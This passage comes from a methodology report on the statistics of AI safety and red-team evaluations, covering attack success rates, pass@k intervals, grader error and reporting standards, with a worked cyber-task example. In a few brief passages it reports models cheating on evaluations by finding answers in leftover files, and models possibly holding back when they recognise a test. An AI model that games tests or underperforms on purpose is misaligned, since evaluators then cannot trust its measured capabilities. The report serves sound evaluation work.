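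The formula also gives the number of prompts a test needs. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The test then has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

These figures depend heavily on which two rates are compared. If the acceptable rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5% and the unsafe rate stayed at 1%, 520 harmless answers would divide the odds by about 110 instead of 14. Evaluators should therefore state both rates and explain why they matter.

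Kaur reports, as a headline result, that at a 1% harm rate a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Both are evidence of safety when the test has 520 answers, because the unsafe model would be expected to give about five harmful ones and the acceptable model about 2.6. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh proof that the model is capable of harm. Kaur treats whether the model is capable of harm as a separate question, on which a reproduced harmful answer is strong evidence and a clean result is nearly worthless.

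The same reasoning applies to attack campaigns and shows why a test must separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, as much as about 4,400 prompts at a 0.1% harm rate. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. If the rates were 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real rates are hard to measure, especially for safe models.

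To estimate the success rate for unsafe models, evaluators can run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report their success rates. Zero Energy already has a suitable reference model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a later model fails there, nobody can argue that the range is unsolvable. The comparison is less informative if the later model recognizes the test and holds back but the reference model did not.

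### Comparing two success rates

Evaluators often want to claim that one model is more dangerous than another, or that a safeguard has helped. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. "Conceptual coherence" means the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which usually requires the same k and the same kind of attacker. "Measurement validity" means the reported rates measure those quantities accurately.

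Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on a Llama 2 model. The first method collected 392 answers to each request and used the most promising one, while the second got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better, and a confidence interval around each rate wouldn't help. They suggest a fairer test that would also give the second method 392 tries, using prompts from different stages of its search.

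Repeating an unmodified request is a strong baseline for any claim about the best of many tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with high randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the 5-point difference isn't reliable. Still, most of the attack's apparent success could have come from repetition.

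Even when two models get the same number of attempts (k), grading errors can make them look different when they aren't. In one example, both models give harmful answers half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it marks too many of one model's harmless answers as harmful and misses too many of the other's harmful answers, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%. Evaluators should therefore check the grader's accuracy separately for each model they compare.

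Unequal numbers of runs cause the same problem in capability tests. For its April chart of progress on The Last Ones, AISI states that it ran some models ten times with the full token budget and others five times. This doesn't bias a comparison of average steps. But if two models were equally good, the one run ten times would have the higher best score two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. Readers can allow for this because AISI published the number of runs, but they can't do the same for Irregular's "at least once" results.

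### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the claim is about.

| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One pass/fail task | Clopper-Pearson interval for p, converted to pass@k | Very wide when k is close to n or larger |
| Average pass@k on these particular tasks, n at least 2k | Unbiased estimate, with an error for each task | Says nothing about other tasks; unreliable with very few successes |
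| Average pass@k on a wider kind of task | Clopper-Pearson interval for the number of tasks solved within k attempts; with many tasks, a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks | Tasks must be random draws |
| Average pass@k with k larger than n | Model-free bounds, with any fitted curve reported separately | The curve's interval assumes that its shape is right |
| Best graded score in k attempts | A limit from the highest observed scores, or a band to cover every k | An upper limit on the median needs at least 4.3k attempts |
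| Highest score the setup could produce | Subsampling or the extremal bootstrap | Needs hundreds of attempts and a known tail shape |
| Attempts that build on earlier ones | Whole campaigns as the unit | Few observations, each of them expensive |
| Best of several strategies | New attempts with the chosen strategy, or simultaneous intervals | Evaluators must count abandoned strategies in simultaneous intervals |

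When evaluators can make only a few attempts at each of many tasks, they may want to use a fitted distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several Beta distributions, which can fit a mix of easy and hard tasks better than a single Beta distribution can. The intervals still depend on the mixture being right, so the results belong with the fitted curves in the table.

### What to publish

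Readers can recalculate most of these intervals themselves if a report contains the following:

- the claim, including k and the reason for choosing it
- the number of tasks, how the evaluators chose them, and the number of attempts n at each
- the number of successes on each task, not only the average
- the model version, prompt, tools, token budget and safeguards
- every strategy the evaluators tried, including abandoned ones, and how they chose the final one
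- the stopping rule and any excluded runs
- the grader, how many successes people checked and how many they rejected
- the method used for each interval, and whether it covers only these tasks or a wider kind.

Developers have often left out even the basic counts. In nine model reports from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. In that result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

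Excluded runs can matter as much as missing counts. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run on Zero Energy gives a 95% lower limit on p of 76%, while counting it as a failure gives 66%. Excluding the run is reasonable if the interruption had nothing to do with the model, and disclosing the exclusion lets readers do both calculations.

### A worked report

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 10% of a certain kind of cyber task within ten attempts. Evaluators first try four setups on separate practice tasks and commit to the best one. They then draw 30 tasks at random from a large pool and make 20 independent attempts at each, with no early stopping.

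The grader passes 72 of the 600 attempts. People check all 72 and reject two in which the model cheated by finding the answer in a leftover file. Each was the only passing attempt on its task, so the number of tasks solved at least once falls from 12 to 10. Such checks are worthwhile because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

| Confirmed successes in 20 attempts | Number of tasks | Estimated pass@10 for each |
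|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | more than 99.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 100% |

The average pass@10 is 26%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 33% for these 30 tasks alone. To estimate the rate for this kind of task in general, the evaluators had planned to count the tasks solved within the first ten attempts. Eight of the 30 were solved, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 12% to 46%. The whole interval is above 10%, so the developer should add the safeguards.

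If the developer's threshold had been 30%, the result would have been inconclusive, and the developer would have needed a rule for that case. Using more tasks might not have resolved this. If the model had solved 16 of 60 tasks, the interval would still be about 16% to 40%.

The results provide very little information about an attacker with 100 attempts. Including sampling error, the model-free bounds on average pass@100 for this kind of task are 17% and 98%.

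A careless summary of the same evaluation might read:

> The model solved 33% of the tasks and is not capable of solving the rest.

The 33% is the share of tasks solved in 20 attempts, but the developer's rule concerns ten attempts. The sentence also omits the uncertainty interval and the setup. It implies that the model can't do the tasks it failed, which 20 attempts per task can't establish. Putting the overall success rate, 70 out of 600, into the pass@k formula would be another easy mistake. It gives a pass@10 of 71%, nearly three times the correct estimate.

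A sound summary is longer:

> We estimate that this version of the model, with the tools and token budget described below, solves 26% of tasks of this kind within ten independent attempts (95% interval: 12% to 46%). This is above our 10% threshold. We tested 30 randomly chosen tasks 20 times each and checked every success by hand. The model failed every attempt on 20 of the tasks, but we can't rule out that it would solve some of them with more attempts or a better setup.
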